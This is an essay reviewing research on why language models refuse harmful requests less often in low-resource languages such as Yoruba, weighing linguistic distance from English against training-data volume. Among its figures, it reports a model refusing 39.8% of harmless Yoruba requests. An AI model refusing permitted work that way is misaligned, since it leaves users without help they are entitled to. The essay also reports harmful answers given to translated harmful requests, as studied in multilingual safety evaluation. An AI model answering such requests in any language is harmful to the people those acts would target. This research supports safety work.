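# Does a language's distance from English predict how well a model's refusals carry over to it?

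## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are programs that generate text in answer to a user's request. The companies that release them train them to decline requests for help with harmful acts such as fraud or attacks on computer systems. This training works far better in some languages than in others. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave 572 harmful requests in each language to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. It declined 92.7% of them in English and 20.8% in Yoruba, a language of tens of millions of people in and around Nigeria. Google Translate supplied the Yoruba versions, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each reply as a refusal or not. Its classifications matched human ones in 92.5% of 600 checked cases, and its errors more often counted a non-refusal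 as a refusal, so the true Yoruba figure may be lower.

Researchers have reported gaps like this one since 2023, and they still disagree about the cause. Yoruba differs from English in ancestry, grammar and almost all of its vocabulary, and any of these differences might stop refusals learned in English from carrying over. But the web also holds very little Yoruba text, so a model learns the language badly. Whether distance from English predicts anything about refusals depends on how much of its apparent effect remains after accounting for the amount of text in each language.

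### Where a model's languages and refusals come from

A model learns its languages in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. Anthropic, for instance, says that Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from September 2026, got its language capabilities from pretraining on large and diverse datasets and was then trained further. Much of the text comes from the web, where some languages are far more common than others. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists the share that each of 30 languages holds in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. English has 41.06%, followed by German with 5.98% and Japanese with 5.72%. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, have the smallest shares listed, at 0.0001% each, so the archive holds roughly 400,000 times as much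 English as Dzongkha.

Data volume is the amount of text in a language that a model trained on. Developers seldom publish the mix of languages in their training data, so researchers usually estimate data volume from the language's share of Common Crawl. This estimate is rough because developers filter Common Crawl and add other sources.

A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably refuse. Developers teach it to refuse in safety training, by giving it examples of harmful requests paired with refusals or by rewarding replies that human raters or other models judge to be safe. Most of these examples are also in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025), a survey of nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024, reports that existing safety data centre on English or Chinese. The survey also looked at leading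 models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Of the 24 models whose developers had published a technical report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language.

Safety research is also mostly about English. For 2020 the survey found 6 safety papers that dealt only with English and 1 that dealt with any other language; for 2024 the counts were 118 and 35. The gap widened from 5 papers to 83, as the survey notes, but the share of papers covering another language also rose, from about one in seven to a little under one in four. Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as much work as English. Half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, while every paper on other languages did. The survey found papers by searching abstracts for "safe" and "safety".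 It covers only the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, so it misses safety work at the main machine-learning conferences.

In a later review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) selected 50 studies from about 1,500 records and similarly concluded that safety learned in English does not transfer reliably to other languages.

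### What the rates measure

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The unsafe response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share that get a harmful answer. The two rates add up to nearly 100% in English, but their sum can be much lower in other languages, because a reply may neither refuse the request nor be of any use to the person asking.

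A model can refuse less often in one language than in another and still give fewer harmful answers in it, as an early test of GPT-4 shows. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) put 520 harmful instructions to the model in English and twelve other languages, and human annotators sorted the replies into harmful answers, refusals and unclear cases. In English, the model refused 99% of the instructions and answered 1%. In Zulu, it refused 17%, gave harmful answers to 53% and gave unclear replies to 30%. In Hmong, a language of southern China and Southeast Asia, it refused only 5% but gave harmful answers to 29%, because two thirds of its replies made no sense or did something else, such as identifying the language of the request.

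A low unsafe response rate can thus mean that the model barely understood the question. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of refusals in African languages, gives a low safety rating to replies that are harmless only because they are incoherent or off topic, since they give no evidence that the model recognised the danger. This rule matters for comparisons across languages because confused replies are most likely in the languages a model knows least well, and counting them as safe would overstate the model's safety in those languages.

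High refusal rates can mislead too, because a model may refuse harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones. Aziz and colleagues also gave each model 500 harmless requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, about twice Llama's rate, but it also refused 39.8% of the harmless ones. In English, it refused 89.5% of the harmful requests and 0.4% of the harmless ones.

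Safety transfer is the extent to which refusal behaviour trained in one language appears in another. Measuring it properly requires knowing both the language of the model's safety examples and the language of the test. An experimenter who trains a model on English refusals alone and then tests it in Yoruba knows both. With a released model, outsiders mostly have to guess the training language. A high refusal rate in German may come from English examples that carried over, or from German examples that the developer included without saying so. The fall from 92.7% to 20.8% is therefore only weak evidence about transfer, though it is good evidence of a gap in behaviour.

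The size of the gap also varies between models. Google's Gemma-2-9B refused 66.6% of the same Yoruba requests, more than three times Llama's rate. Among newer and much larger models, the differences between languages can be slight, at least for languages with plenty of text. *Section 8*, a set of published notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records minimal differences in harmless responses across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. None of these languages is as short of web text as Yoruba. The most capable models now have nearly equal general ability across languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score in Swahili equal to 99.2% of its English score, compared with 99.5% in Japanese. Those scores measure how well the model does tasks, and a model that understands Swahili almost perfectly could still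 refuse less often in it.

### Two explanations that fit the same figures

The distance explanation is that safety training ties refusal to patterns in English requests, and refusals weaken in languages less like English because fewer of those patterns appear in them. The data explanation is that the model had too little text in the language during pretraining to learn it well, regardless of how closely the language resembles English. As a result, the model both translates the language badly and fails to connect harmful requests in it with refusal.

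If data volume determines how well refusals carry over, more Yoruba text in pretraining should raise refusals in Yoruba without any new safety examples. If distance from English matters, some of the deficit in refusals would remain however much text the developer added, and closing it would take safety examples in Yoruba or perhaps in a similar language.

*Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI systems respond to the coercive control of women, reports that some researchers attribute the gap between languages to the data, while others look at processing inside the model. In the second account, input in many languages tends to pass through English-like internal representations that English safety training can act on. This account is compatible with either distance from English or a lack of data as the underlying cause. A request might fail to reach those representations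 because its language is built so differently from English, or because the model had too little text in that language to learn the conversion.

The 2023 GPT-4 paper attributes the gap to unequal safety training data, which is a separate problem from a lack of pretraining text. The amount of safety data alone is a poor basis for ranking the other languages, because nearly all of them have few safety examples. Unsafe response rates among the paper's four low-resource languages, those with little available data, ranged from 16% in Guarani to 53% in Zulu, and the paper calls for research into which characteristics of a language account for such differences.

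Ranking languages by refusal rate does not answer these questions. Aziz and colleagues grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl and averaged the refusal rates of Qwen, Gemma and Llama in each group. The table adds a count of the Indo-European languages in each group. The Indo-European family includes English, most other European languages, Persian, Hindi and Sinhala.

| Common Crawl share | Languages | Indo-European | Average refusal rate |
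|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese | 8 of 10 | 87.9% |
| 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian | 3 of 7 | 78.9% |
| Below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba | 1 of 6 | 43.9% |

Refusals in this table fall as text becomes scarcer and as the groups include fewer relatives of English, so either could explain the pattern. The two overlap well beyond these 23 languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that African languages together make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text in languages other than English. The largest African family, by languages and by speakers, is Niger-Congo, which has no known relation to English. This overlap makes the two effects hard to separate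 statistically, and adding more languages with the same overlap does not help much. The more useful languages are relatives of English with little text and unrelated languages with plenty of it.

### Three ways to be unlike English

"Unlike English" covers at least three separate claims, and a language can be close to English on one of them and remote on another. (Turning any of them into a number takes a database of language features and a formula.)

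The family claim is that refusals carry over better to languages that share a recent common ancestor with English. It is the vaguest of the three about mechanism, because a model has no access to a language's history and ancestry can matter only through the traits that related languages still share. The word-order claim is that refusals should carry over less well to languages that order sentences differently from English, which puts the verb between subject and object and prepositions before their nouns. The vocabulary claim is that refusals carry over through shared words, because a model that has learned to react to a word in English may also react to the same word, or a recognisable fragment of it, in another language.

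Afrikaans, Japanese and Yoruba are useful test cases because these claims, and the data explanation, rank them differently.

Afrikaans developed from Dutch and belongs to the same Germanic branch as English. The sentence "My hand is in warm water" is correct and spelled the same in both languages, and each word has nearly the same meaning. Afrikaans word order is close to English in simple sentences, but the verb moves to the end in many subordinate clauses. The language has a modest supply of text. Azime and colleagues rank it second among African languages in both Wikipedia articles and FineWeb2 documents, and *AfriqueLLM* (2026) lists about 2.46 billion tokens (the text fragments a model reads) for it in FineWeb2. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) notes that Afrikaans is the only African language in class 3 on the 0-to-5 scale that Joshi and colleagues devised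 in 2020 to grade languages by available data.

Japanese has no known relation to English, puts the verb last, and marks the role of a noun with a particle after it. Its speakers have borrowed thousands of English words, but they normally write them in a Japanese script, so little of the overlap appears in the text a model reads. However, Japanese has the third-largest share of Common Crawl among the 30 languages in the *M-GATE* list.

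Yoruba is also unrelated to English and shares few words with it, but its basic word order is subject, verb, object, as in English, and it uses the Latin alphabet with added marks. FineWeb2 holds about 90 million tokens of Yoruba text, roughly a twenty-seventh of the Afrikaans total.

| If refusals depend on | Afrikaans | Japanese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data volume | Intermediate | Strong | Weak |
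| Family | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Word order | Fairly strong | Weak | Fairly strong |
| Vocabulary | Strong | Weak | Weak |

Each prediction considers one factor alone, but in practice several may act together. The predictions also assume that only text in a language counts as data for it, which is doubtful for Afrikaans because training on a lot of Dutch also helps a model with Afrikaans.

Even so, the table shows why the Yoruba figure at the start does little to separate the possible explanations. Yoruba's data volume, family and vocabulary would each lead us to expect weak refusals. Comparing Japanese with Afrikaans is more informative, because Japanese has more data but Afrikaans is closer to English on all three forms of distance. Comparing Japanese with Yoruba tests data volume against word order, since Japanese has more data, Yoruba's word order is closer to English's, and family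 predicts no difference between them. Unfortunately, there is little research on Afrikaans, where it would help most. In the survey by Yong and colleagues, Afrikaans appears in only one paper, as one of about 30 languages.

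## How distance from English is measured

A statistical test needs a number for each language's distance from English, and calling Yoruba "fairly close" in word order is too vague. Researchers calculate this number in several ways, so two studies can both report the effect of "linguistic distance" on refusals but measure quite different things. Most of the scales run from 0, for languages that match on everything the measure records, to 1, for languages as different as the scale allows. Some widely used figures contain errors that make poorly documented languages look more distant from English than they are.

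### Family trees

Genealogical distance is based on a family tree, usually the one in Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages. Each language sits at the end of a path from the root of its family. The path to Danish runs from Indo-European through Classical Indo-European, Germanic, Northwest Germanic, North Germanic and South Scandinavian. English shares this path as far as Northwest Germanic, then branches into West Germanic.

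Two languages are closer when they share more of their paths through the language family tree. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve, 2025) uses the proportion of nodes that the two paths share. *DistaLs* (van der Goot, Ploeger and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit of many distance measures, divides the number of shared steps by the depth of the deeper language. It gives any two languages from different families the maximum distance of 1.

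Japanese, Yoruba, Arabic and Chinese are therefore all exactly 1 away from English, so the measure cannot rank them. The numbers are rough even within a family. Linguists have divided some branches more finely than others, often because the branch is large or well studied, and a longer path makes the shared part look smaller.

A second version replaces the tree with a list of yes-or-no entries. It comes from URIEL, a database that describes languages as rows of numbers (Littell, Mortensen and colleagues, 2017, *URIEL and lang2vec*). English and German have a 1 for Indo-European, Germanic and West Germanic. French has a 1 for Indo-European and Romance, and a 0 for the Germanic branches. Ng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Modality Matching Matters*, object that this ignores the tree's hierarchy, because belonging to Indo-European, which German shares with Hindi, counts as much as belonging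 to Germanic, which it shares with English. They instead place the whole tree in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows as fast as the branches multiply. In ten dimensions, a language's true ancestors had an average rank of 1.4 among its nearest points, compared with 56 in ordinary flat space.

### Structural features

Typological distance measures how much languages differ in grammar and sound. Much of the research on language models takes these features from the URIEL database, using its query software, lang2vec. Littell and colleagues built URIEL from older databases, including the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), and turned each fact into one or more yes-or-no entries. URIEL has 103 features of syntax, 28 of phonology and 158 that record which kinds of sound a language has.

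Six of the syntactic features are enough to show the calculation. An adposition is a word like "in" or "under". It comes before its noun in English and usually in German, but after its noun in Hindi.

| Feature | English | German | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb-object order | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Subject-object-verb order | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Subject before verb | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adposition before noun | 1 | 1 | 0 |
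| Adposition after noun | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Adjective before noun | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On *lang2vec*, the software's documentation page on PyPI, the first two features appear as S_SVO and S_SOV. German has a 1 for both there because the linguist Matthew Dryer gives it both word orders in *Languages with two Dominant Orders of Subject, Object, and Verb*, and URIEL allows a language to have more than one.

Treating each column as a vector, u or v, the usual formulas are:

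- cosine similarity: S = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)
- cosine distance: 1 − S
- angular distance: (2/π) × arccos(S)

When features are coded only as zeros and ones, S is the number of features that both languages have, divided by the square root of the product of their totals. English has four of the six features, German has five, and they share four, so S is 4/√20, or 0.89. The factor of 2 in the angular formula lets the result range from 0 to 1, since vectors without negative entries are never more than a right angle apart.

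Blaschke and colleagues use a simpler alternative, Gower's coefficient, which for yes-or-no features is the share of entries on which two languages differ.

| Pair | S | Cosine distance | Angular distance | Share of features that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and German | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| German and Hindi | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| English and Hindi | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

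All three formulas rank these pairs in the same order, but they might rank a longer list differently. The cosine and angular versions ignore features that both languages lack, while Gower's coefficient counts a shared absence as agreement.

The choice of features can matter more than the formula. In the example, the two word-order rows record almost the same fact, as do the two adposition rows, so one difference between English and Hindi counts twice. Dropping the second row of each pair lowers the angular distance between English and Hindi from 0.67 to 0.50, and between English and German to 0. Ng and colleagues criticize the full URIEL database for the same redundancy, and they merge its correlated features into 325 groups before measuring distance.

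A single number also doesn't show which features differ. *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture* (2025) tests an alternative that keeps a separate entry for each feature both languages have. This could show, for example, whether differences in adpositions affect how well refusals carry over while differences in adjectives do not. But it needs many more languages than most safety studies test.

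### Missing values

Linguists have not described most languages in enough detail to fill such a table. URIEL had some syntactic data for 2,654 languages, but only 34% of the possible values for them. Littell and colleagues therefore offered a second set of vectors that predicted every missing value. Their method finds the ten languages most similar to the target language, based on family, location and known features, and takes a weighted vote among them. In testing, it predicted 92.93% of known values correctly. This approach is useful for a language like Slovak, for which URIEL had indexed no syntactic features, but it is also risky. Czech is a good guide to Slovak syntax, while Hungarian, which is also spoken nearby, is a very bad one.

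Predictions of this kind copy values from related and neighbouring languages, so grammatical distance starts to measure family and geography as well. In the comparison by van der Goot and colleagues, the correlation between URIEL distance and family-tree distance is 0.14 without the predictions and 0.47 with them. The correlation with location rises from 0.11 to 0.32. The two versions cover somewhat different pairs of languages, so the predictions may not account for all of the rise. Still, using the completed vectors makes it harder to tell a word-order effect from a family effect.

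URIEL also came with ready-made distances, which handled missing values much worse. Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024) tried to recalculate these distances in *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity*. The documentation was ambiguous about the formula, the source data and the treatment of missing values, so they tested the possible combinations. Angular distance, with a feature counted as present if any source reported it, reproduced 93.36% of the syntactic distances to two decimal places. Vectors with missing values filled in by prediction reproduced only 2.46%, so the ready-made distances almost certainly did not use the predictions.

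The match also depended on two strange rules for missing values. If a language had some values, each missing one counted as 0, the same as a recorded absence. If it had none, every entry counted as 1.

Suppose a language matches English on all six features in the example, but linguists have recorded only that it has subject-verb-object order and puts the subject before the verb. With zeros in the gaps, its angular distance from English is 0.50, much farther than German's 0.30, although the true distance is 0. A language with no data becomes a row of ones, and its distance from English is 0.39, much closer than Hindi. Any two languages without data are at distance 0 from each other.

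Toossi and colleagues found no syntactic data for 1,735 of the 4,005 languages with ready-made distances, and no typological data of any kind for 1,251 (31%). Blaschke and colleagues report that lang2vec also returns the maximum distance for some languages no matter which language they are compared with. They calculated their own distances, skipping any feature missing for either language and dropping pairs where fewer than half the features had data for both.

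Languages with little web text also tend to have sparse grammatical records. If missing entries in those records increase a language's measured distance from English, that distance partly measures how little anyone has written in or about the language. It could then predict weak refusals even if grammar had no effect.

### What URIEL+ changed

In *URIEL+*, Khan, Shipton and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the database to deal with these problems. They added data from five more sources. The largest of these for grammar is Grambank, which describes about 2,500 languages. The number of languages with real data behind their typological distances rose from 2,724 to 4,366, and the number with syntactic data rose from 2,269 to 3,730.

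URIEL+ calculates each distance on request, using angular distance by default, and returns no number for two languages that have no features in common. To get one, users can choose among three methods of predicting the missing values. The best of these, SoftImpute, correctly recovered 88.75% of deliberately hidden values, compared with 80.24% for filling in averages. The test could only hide values from languages that someone has described, so accuracy could well be lower for barely documented languages. URIEL+ also gives each distance confidence scores, which reflect how much data is missing, how closely the sources agree and how good the predictions are.

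Croatian and Serbian show the improvement most clearly. Many linguists treat them as one language, but URIEL gave them a typological distance of 0.90, which URIEL+ reduces to 0.00. The syntactic distance between English and French, which already had plenty of data, barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.45.

The new distances may not be close to specialists' estimates. Khan and colleagues compared both databases with a linguists' measure on 20 pairs of Central and South American languages. The rank correlation was −0.05 for the old database and 0.19 for the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few pairs. After the merger, 87% of all values were still missing. Grammar accounts for 607 of the roughly 800 typological features, so the overall distance reflects little about sound, and the database has no information on writing systems.

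### Dominant word order alone

Some comparisons reduce grammar to one feature, the usual order of subject, object and verb. Dryer's WALS chapter, *Order of Subject, Object and Verb*, classifies languages by simple statements in which both subject and object contain a noun, such as "The dog chased the cat". An order counts as dominant if it is about twice as common as any other. Of the 1,376 languages covered, 564 use subject-object-verb order, 488, including English, use subject-verb-object, and 95 use verb-subject-object. Another 40 have one of the three rarer orders, and 189 have no dominant order.

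The measure is 0 for a language in the same word-order class as English and 1 for any other. It needs very little data and is easy to interpret, but its results are odd. *Syntactic Typology Features Catalog* lists English, Mandarin, Swahili and Yoruba as subject-verb-object languages, so the other three are at distance 0 from English even though they are unrelated to it. German, one of English's closest major relatives, is at distance 1, because it puts the verb second in main clauses and last in most subordinate ones, and WALS assigns it no single order.

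Languages in the same class can also differ widely in the rest of their word order. Unlike English, Yoruba and Swahili put adjectives after nouns, and Mandarin puts relative clauses before nouns. A finding that refusals carry over better to subject-verb-object languages would therefore be hard to interpret. That class also includes more than a third of the WALS sample, ranging from Yoruba, which has very little web text, to Chinese, which has a great deal.

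### Shared vocabulary

Lexical distance is commonly measured from either word lists or running text. For word lists, most researchers use the Automated Similarity Judgment Program (ASJP), which holds short lists of phonetically spelled words for basic concepts in about 6,000 languages. For each concept, they count the fewest letters they must insert, delete or replace to turn one language's word into the other's, then divide by the length of the longer word. They average the results over the list.

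Ordinary spelling is enough to illustrate the calculation. Turning English "water" into German "Wasser" takes two edits, and dividing by the six letters of the longer word gives a distance of 0.33. Turning "water" into Hindi "pani" takes four edits, and the longer word has five letters, so the distance is 0.80. Blaschke and colleagues use a refined version that accounts for regular sound correspondences between languages.

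Word lists reflect borrowing as well as common descent. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026), which uses ASJP scores as a stand-in for relatedness, warns that they are not a reconstructed family-tree distance. Word lists also miss some borrowing. The basic words of English are mostly Germanic, but much of its formal and technical vocabulary comes from French and Latin, so a list of basic concepts understates how many words English shares with French. Harmful requests often depend on words such as "virus" or "explosive", which no list of basic concepts includes.

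The second form looks at the tokens a model actually reads, which a program called a tokeniser cuts from the text. If A and B are the sets of tokens found in samples of two languages, their overlap is:

- Jaccard overlap: |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Token overlap is the number of tokens found in both languages' text samples divided by the number found in either. The sentence "My hand is in warm water" is spelled the same in Afrikaans and English, so the two versions have an overlap of 1. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026) applies the same formula to whole words, short character sequences and tokens from the opening paragraphs of 2,000 random Wikipedia articles in each language.

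Overlap is the only one of these measures that describes something the model processes, so it is the natural test of the vocabulary claim. But it depends heavily on writing system. In van der Goot and colleagues' figures, distance based on character frequencies has a correlation of 0.86 with difference in script, while ASJP distance, which uses phonetic spelling, has a correlation of only 0.07. Overlap also varies between models because their tokenisers differ. Tokenisers tend to cut languages with little training text into very short pieces, often single letters. Two languages in the Latin alphabet can share many of those pieces without sharing any words, so the overlap then reflects scarcity of data as much as vocabulary.

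### Where the measures disagree

*DistaLs* reports scores on all its measures for two pairs of languages. Frisian and Danish are both Germanic, and Dutch and Mandarin are unrelated.

| Measure | Frisian and Danish | Dutch and Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Family tree | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Grammar (Grambank) | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Grammar of numerals only (Grambank) | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Grammar and sound (URIEL) | 0.16 | 0.32 |
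| Set of speech sounds | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Word lists (ASJP) | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Script | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Common character sequences | 0.59 | 0.87 |

In most rows, Frisian and Danish are closer to each other than Dutch and Mandarin are, but the sets of speech sounds hardly distinguish the two pairs, and Dutch and Mandarin match perfectly on numerals. The values also have no common scale. Dutch and Mandarin, which are unrelated, score 0.50 on the word lists, while Frisian and Danish, which are related, score 0.53 on the family tree.

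Whether Hindi or Yoruba is closer to English depends on the method. Hindi is closer by language family, but Yoruba is closer by dominant word order and script. Methods also disagree about Hindi and Urdu. The two are nearly one language in everyday speech, but Hindi uses the Devanagari script and Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script, so text overlap puts them far apart and makes Urdu look closer to Persian. *Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages* (2026), which derives distance from a model's internal processing, puts Urdu closer to Hindi (1.27) than to Persian (1.49).

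How closely the measures agree depends on which languages a study includes. Blaschke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between lexical similarity and family relatedness among their 263 languages. Across the thousands of languages in *DistaLs*, the correlation is 0.47, probably in part because most pairs are unrelated and all get the maximum family-tree distance. Safety studies usually test a few dozen languages at most, many of them European, so their samples look more like Blaschke and colleagues'. When the correlation is 0.87, it is very hard to distinguish an effect of vocabulary from an effect of family. The effect of grammar is easier to separate, since grammatical similarity had a correlation of about 0.57 with each of the other two measures in Blaschke and colleagues' study.

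### The choice of reference language

All these formulas can compare any two languages, whether or not one is English. On ordinary tasks, researchers can choose any training language, and English is often a poor choice. In *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Ng, Rifandi and colleagues (2026) trained two older multilingual models on many languages in turn and tested each version on the others. When XLM-R was trained to label parts of speech, always choosing English gave scores 24.8% below those from the best training language for each test language. Choosing the closest language by an average of six distances cut the shortfall to 15.7%. But the closest language is not always the best one to train on. On one topic-classification test, choosing it gave scores 27.9% below the best, compared with 13.0% for English.

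To refuse a request, a model must have learned both to understand it and to connect it with refusing, and each may have its own reference language. The relevant distance for understanding is to the nearest language with plenty of pretraining text, while for refusing it is to the language of the safety examples. In a model trained mostly on English at both stages, such as Llama, the main reference language for both is English. If the safety examples are in several languages, it is reasonable to use the distance to the closest one.

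For a model built mainly on Chinese, distance from English can differ from distance from the language of its safety examples. The difference depends on the measure. If the safety examples are in Chinese, Burmese is no longer at the maximum family distance, because both languages are Sino-Tibetan, while German and French move to the maximum. Japanese gains considerable text overlap because it uses many Chinese characters. Dominant word order gives the same values from either language, because Chinese and English are in the same class. A researcher who measured everything from English might see strong refusals in Burmese and weak ones in German, and wrongly conclude that distance has no effect, because the relevant distance is from Chinese. Developers of Chinese models probably use safety examples in both Chinese and English, and outsiders rarely know the proportions.

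Suppose a developer takes a model whose refusals come from English examples and continues its pretraining on a large amount of Swedish text. Icelandic, a relative of Swedish with far less text, is still as far from English as before, but the model may now understand Icelandic requests better, and refuse more of the harmful ones, because it has learned a closely related language. If the developer also adds refusals in Swedish, English is no longer the only source of the model's refusals, and either change could explain a rise in Icelandic refusals. Separating the two effects would require comparing a version of the model given only the added Swedish text with one given the Swedish refusals too.

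When a language has a close relative with plenty of training text, the effect of its distance from English is harder to separate from the effect of data. Dutch text, for example, helps a model with Afrikaans, so a study that adjusts only for Afrikaans's share of web text will attribute some of that help to Afrikaans's closeness to English.

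## What distance predicts on ordinary language tasks

The expectation that distance from English affects refusals comes from a standard experiment on language models. Researchers take a model trained on text in many languages, train it further on a task with examples in one language, and test it on the same task in another language without examples in that language. If distance matters, scores should fall as the two languages become less alike. Teaching a model to refuse in English and then testing it in Yoruba is the same experiment with refusal as the task.

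Scores usually fall when a model trained on English examples is tested in another language, but by widely varying amounts. In *From Zero to Hero*, Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) trained two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English examples of five tasks. In the task of picking out the names of people, places and organisations, mBERT scored 2.6 points lower in Italian than in English and 31.7 points lower in Arabic. Italian, unlike Arabic, is related to English, but it also has a larger Wikipedia, which is where mBERT learned its languages. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of the amount of training data.

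### Distance and data in earlier studies

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning*, studied which language should supply the training examples when another language has too few. They covered four tasks: translation into English; entity linking, which matches a name to its entry in an English database; part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on; and parsing, which identifies how the words in a sentence depend on each other. For each task, they trained models on hundreds or thousands of language pairs, then scored how well each measure picked out the best training languages, with 100 being a perfect ranking.

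| Measure used to choose | Translation | Entity linking | Tagging | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 28.6 | 30.7 | 13.4 | 52.3 |
| Family distance | 24.2 | 50.9 | 14.8 | 32.0 |
| Syntactic distance | 14.8 | 46.4 | 4.1 | 22.9 |
| Geographic distance | 15.1 | 49.5 | 15.7 | 46.4 |
| Relative size of the datasets | 3.7 | 0.3 | 9.5 | 24.8 |
| All features combined | 51.1 | 63.0 | 28.9 | 65.0 |

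No single measure was best throughout, and syntactic distance was never the best, even for parsing. The most useful languages were not always similar to the target language. For translating Bengali, they were Hungarian, Turkish and Vietnamese, while Bengali's relatives Hindi and Marathi ranked 27th and 41st. Dataset size was a poor predictor alone but became one of the most influential features for translation and tagging when the ranking program combined it with others. These results are dated because the models had no modern multilingual pretraining. The distances also came from URIEL, so they may include its errors with missing values.

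Lauscher and colleagues' experiment is closer to the refusal question because the models were always trained on the tasks in English. They correlated scores in the other languages with each language's syntactic similarity to English and with the amount of text in that language used to pretrain each model. The two tasks involving meaning were inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and answering questions about a paragraph.

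| Task | Syntactic similarity (mBERT, XLM-R) | Amount of text (mBERT, XLM-R) |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 0.92, 0.77 | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Tagging | 0.90, 0.68 | 0.47, 0.54 |
| Finding names | 0.60, 0.49 | 0.42, 0.37 |
| Inference | 0.87, 0.88 | 0.77, 0.70 |
| Question answering | 0.84, 0.69 | 0.89, 0.81 |

The amount of text generally mattered more for the two meaning tasks than for the other three. Lauscher and colleagues suggest that a model needs more text to learn what sentences mean than to learn how they are built. But syntactic similarity also correlated very strongly with inference scores, and when they combined the measures to predict those scores for XLM-R, syntactic similarity and the amount of text received almost equal weight.

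These correlations warrant caution because each comes from only 11 to 14 languages, and the languages closer to English also tended to have more text. Similarity in sound systems had a correlation of 0.85 with XLM-R's question-answering scores, even though the model processes only text. Similarity in sound probably correlates with something else that improves scores, and the same could be true of similarity in syntax.

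The results for individual languages suggest something different from the averages. On inference, XLM-R lost 20.2 points in Swahili, the most of any language tested, although Swahili shares its dominant word order and alphabet with English. It lost 14.2 points in Hindi, which is related to English, but only 11.0 in Chinese and 9.7 in Vietnamese, which are not.

The same team then added a few training examples in the test language. For mBERT, ten sentences raised the average parsing score by 13.7 points, and a thousand raised it by 29.8. A thousand examples raised the inference score by only 2.2. The parser may mostly have needed examples of how the task applied to a new grammar, and a few are enough to show that. Inference may have been limited by the model's knowledge of the language itself, which a thousand examples do little to improve.

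Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, studied models that were supposedly trained only on English. The training collections also contained other languages, from about 300,000 non-English tokens in one collection to 406 million in another. RoBERTa's training text was 0.78% non-English. Its performance in a language had an absolute correlation of 0.51 to 0.69 with the amount of training text in that language, but only 0.26 to 0.35 with the language's syntactic distance from English.

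The result was less clear for the other models. For BERT, the two correlations with tagging were about equal, and for T5 the correlation with syntactic distance was larger. Blevins and Zettlemoyer attribute this partly to tokenisers that replace unfamiliar characters with a placeholder, which makes extra text in some scripts useless. They did not retrain any model on purely English text, so the evidence is correlational.

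Text volume predicted RoBERTa's tagging scores better than syntax did, while the opposite held for mBERT. One likely reason is that RoBERTa was trained on so little text in most languages that any extra helped a great deal. Another is that Blevins and Zettlemoyer fine-tuned their taggers on examples in the test language, so their scores measure how well a model has learned that language rather than whether a skill learned in English carries over to it.

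Philippy, Guo and Haddadan (2023) reviewed the conflicting results in *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They concluded that the amount of pretraining text matters more for tasks about meaning, while word order and shared vocabulary matter more for tasks about grammar. They could not fully explain some of the disagreements between studies. Two studies found vocabulary overlap more useful for grammatical tasks than for inference, and a third found the reverse, possibly because it used a different kind of regression.

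### A comparison of 263 languages

The most thorough test so far is the 2025 study by Blaschke and colleagues. It covers 263 languages from 33 families, far more than most earlier work, and compares two grammatical tasks, tagging and parsing, with one about meaning, topic classification. For tagging and parsing, the researchers took existing models trained on 70 languages and tested them on 153. For each of 194 languages, they also trained a small classifier on 701 sentences to assign one of seven topics, then tested every classifier on every language. The sentences were translations of one another across languages, so every language had the same content and number of examples.

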